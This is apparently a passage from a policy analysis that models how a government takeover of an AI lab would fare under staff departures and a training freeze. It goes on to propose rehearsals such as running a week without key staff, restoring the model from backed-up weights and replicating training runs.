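The freeze works as a way of keeping custody of the lab, but the government has to restart training by day 120 or give up on catching up with the downloadable models. Each month of the freeze sets the lab back two months, one because it makes no progress and another because it has to replace the researchers who left. The service keeps running for the full 180 days only because replacement operators join. Without them, the number of operators would drop below 40 just after day 120.

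The lab still passes the test for continued development on day 180, but it is clearly in trouble. Even if nobody else resigns, a lab working at 40 percent of its old pace falls another 0.6 months behind every month and reaches the three-month threshold around day 240. Tracking the average time from idea to result would have given much more notice. If the slowdown showed up entirely as longer experiments, that average would be 50 percent above its old level by about day 100. Officials could commit to changing either the terms for staff or the goal once it reaches that level.

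The verdict depends most on the assumption about which people leave. The next table keeps departures at 60 and changes only who leaves.

| The 60 who leave | Guards on day 180 | Operators on day 180 | Months behind | Goals that have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent of each group | 21 | 45 | 1.8 | None, except a freeze meant to end in a restart |
| 60 researchers | 30 | 60 | 3.0 | Continued development |
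| 30 researchers and 30 operators | 30 | 30 | 1.5 | Maintained service and continued development |
| 40 researchers and 20 guards | 10 | 60 | 2.0 | All three |

The other assumptions matter less, though the timing of departures matters almost as much. If the lab loses three people's work with each researcher who leaves, it is 2.7 months behind on day 180, still within the limit. If everyone who leaves resigns in the first week, the lab is 3.6 months behind and development has failed. The maintained service fails too, because the lab drops to 35 operators before any replacements are ready. Only the freeze still succeeds as custody. A report that 30 percent of key people have left therefore helps officials little unless it also lists their jobs and departure dates.

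### Rehearsals before a takeover

A government could learn some of this beforehand if the lab agreed to rehearsals, perhaps as a condition of a contract for essential services. The results would also be useful to the lab, since it can lose key people to illness or competitors.

**A week without named key people.** Managers send home ten people from the list of tasks that only one or two people can do, and cut off their access to the company's systems. A referee can call someone back if customers or the weights are in danger, but each call counts as a failure. Ordinary faults will come up by themselves, since Anthropic's status page listed incidents nearly every day from August 12 to 20, but rare ones may not. If a fault that needs one of the ten happens once a month on average, there is a 79 percent chance that it won't happen during the test week. Testers should therefore cause some faults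 on purpose, which engineers call chaos engineering.

Passing a week-long test without the experts would prove that other people can do the daily work and fix the faults the testers chose. It wouldn't prove that they could manage for six months, because in a week they can put off difficult decisions until the experts return. It would also reveal almost nothing about research.

To test whether the service can be restarted from stored copies, the lab gives a team that doesn't normally do this work an empty cluster, the sealed backup of the weights, and the stored code and instructions. The lab cuts the team off from the usual login system and code servers so that the team can't rely on anything missing from the stored copies. It then compares the restored model's answers with the live model's on the same questions.

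If the answers match, the copies are complete, the encryption keys work, and someone other than the usual operators can restore the service. But a test cluster carries little traffic, so the restored service might still fail under normal load. The test also can't show whether suppliers would provide enough chips or customers would wait.

Having a second team repeat a training run at small scale is a good test of the lab's records, but it shows little about how well the team handles breakdowns. At Meta's failure rate, a cluster 1 percent the size of Meta's would be interrupted only once every 13 days, so officials would need to simulate failures here too. They should also record goodput, the share of computing time that advances the training run, because a team could finish only after redoing a lot of lost work.

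If a second team builds a model that matches the old one, the lab could probably restart after a freeze. This doesn't show that the lab can make a better model, because the team knew from the start that the method worked. The team might pass even if everyone who was good at choosing between untested ideas had left.

Officials could test that judgment separately. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better, sometimes beating human experts. The lab could give the original researchers and the second team the same pairs of ideas, run the experiments and compare how accurately each group predicted the results. The test would need far more than 20 pairs, because a team guessing at random would get at least 14 out of 20 right about 6 percent of the time.
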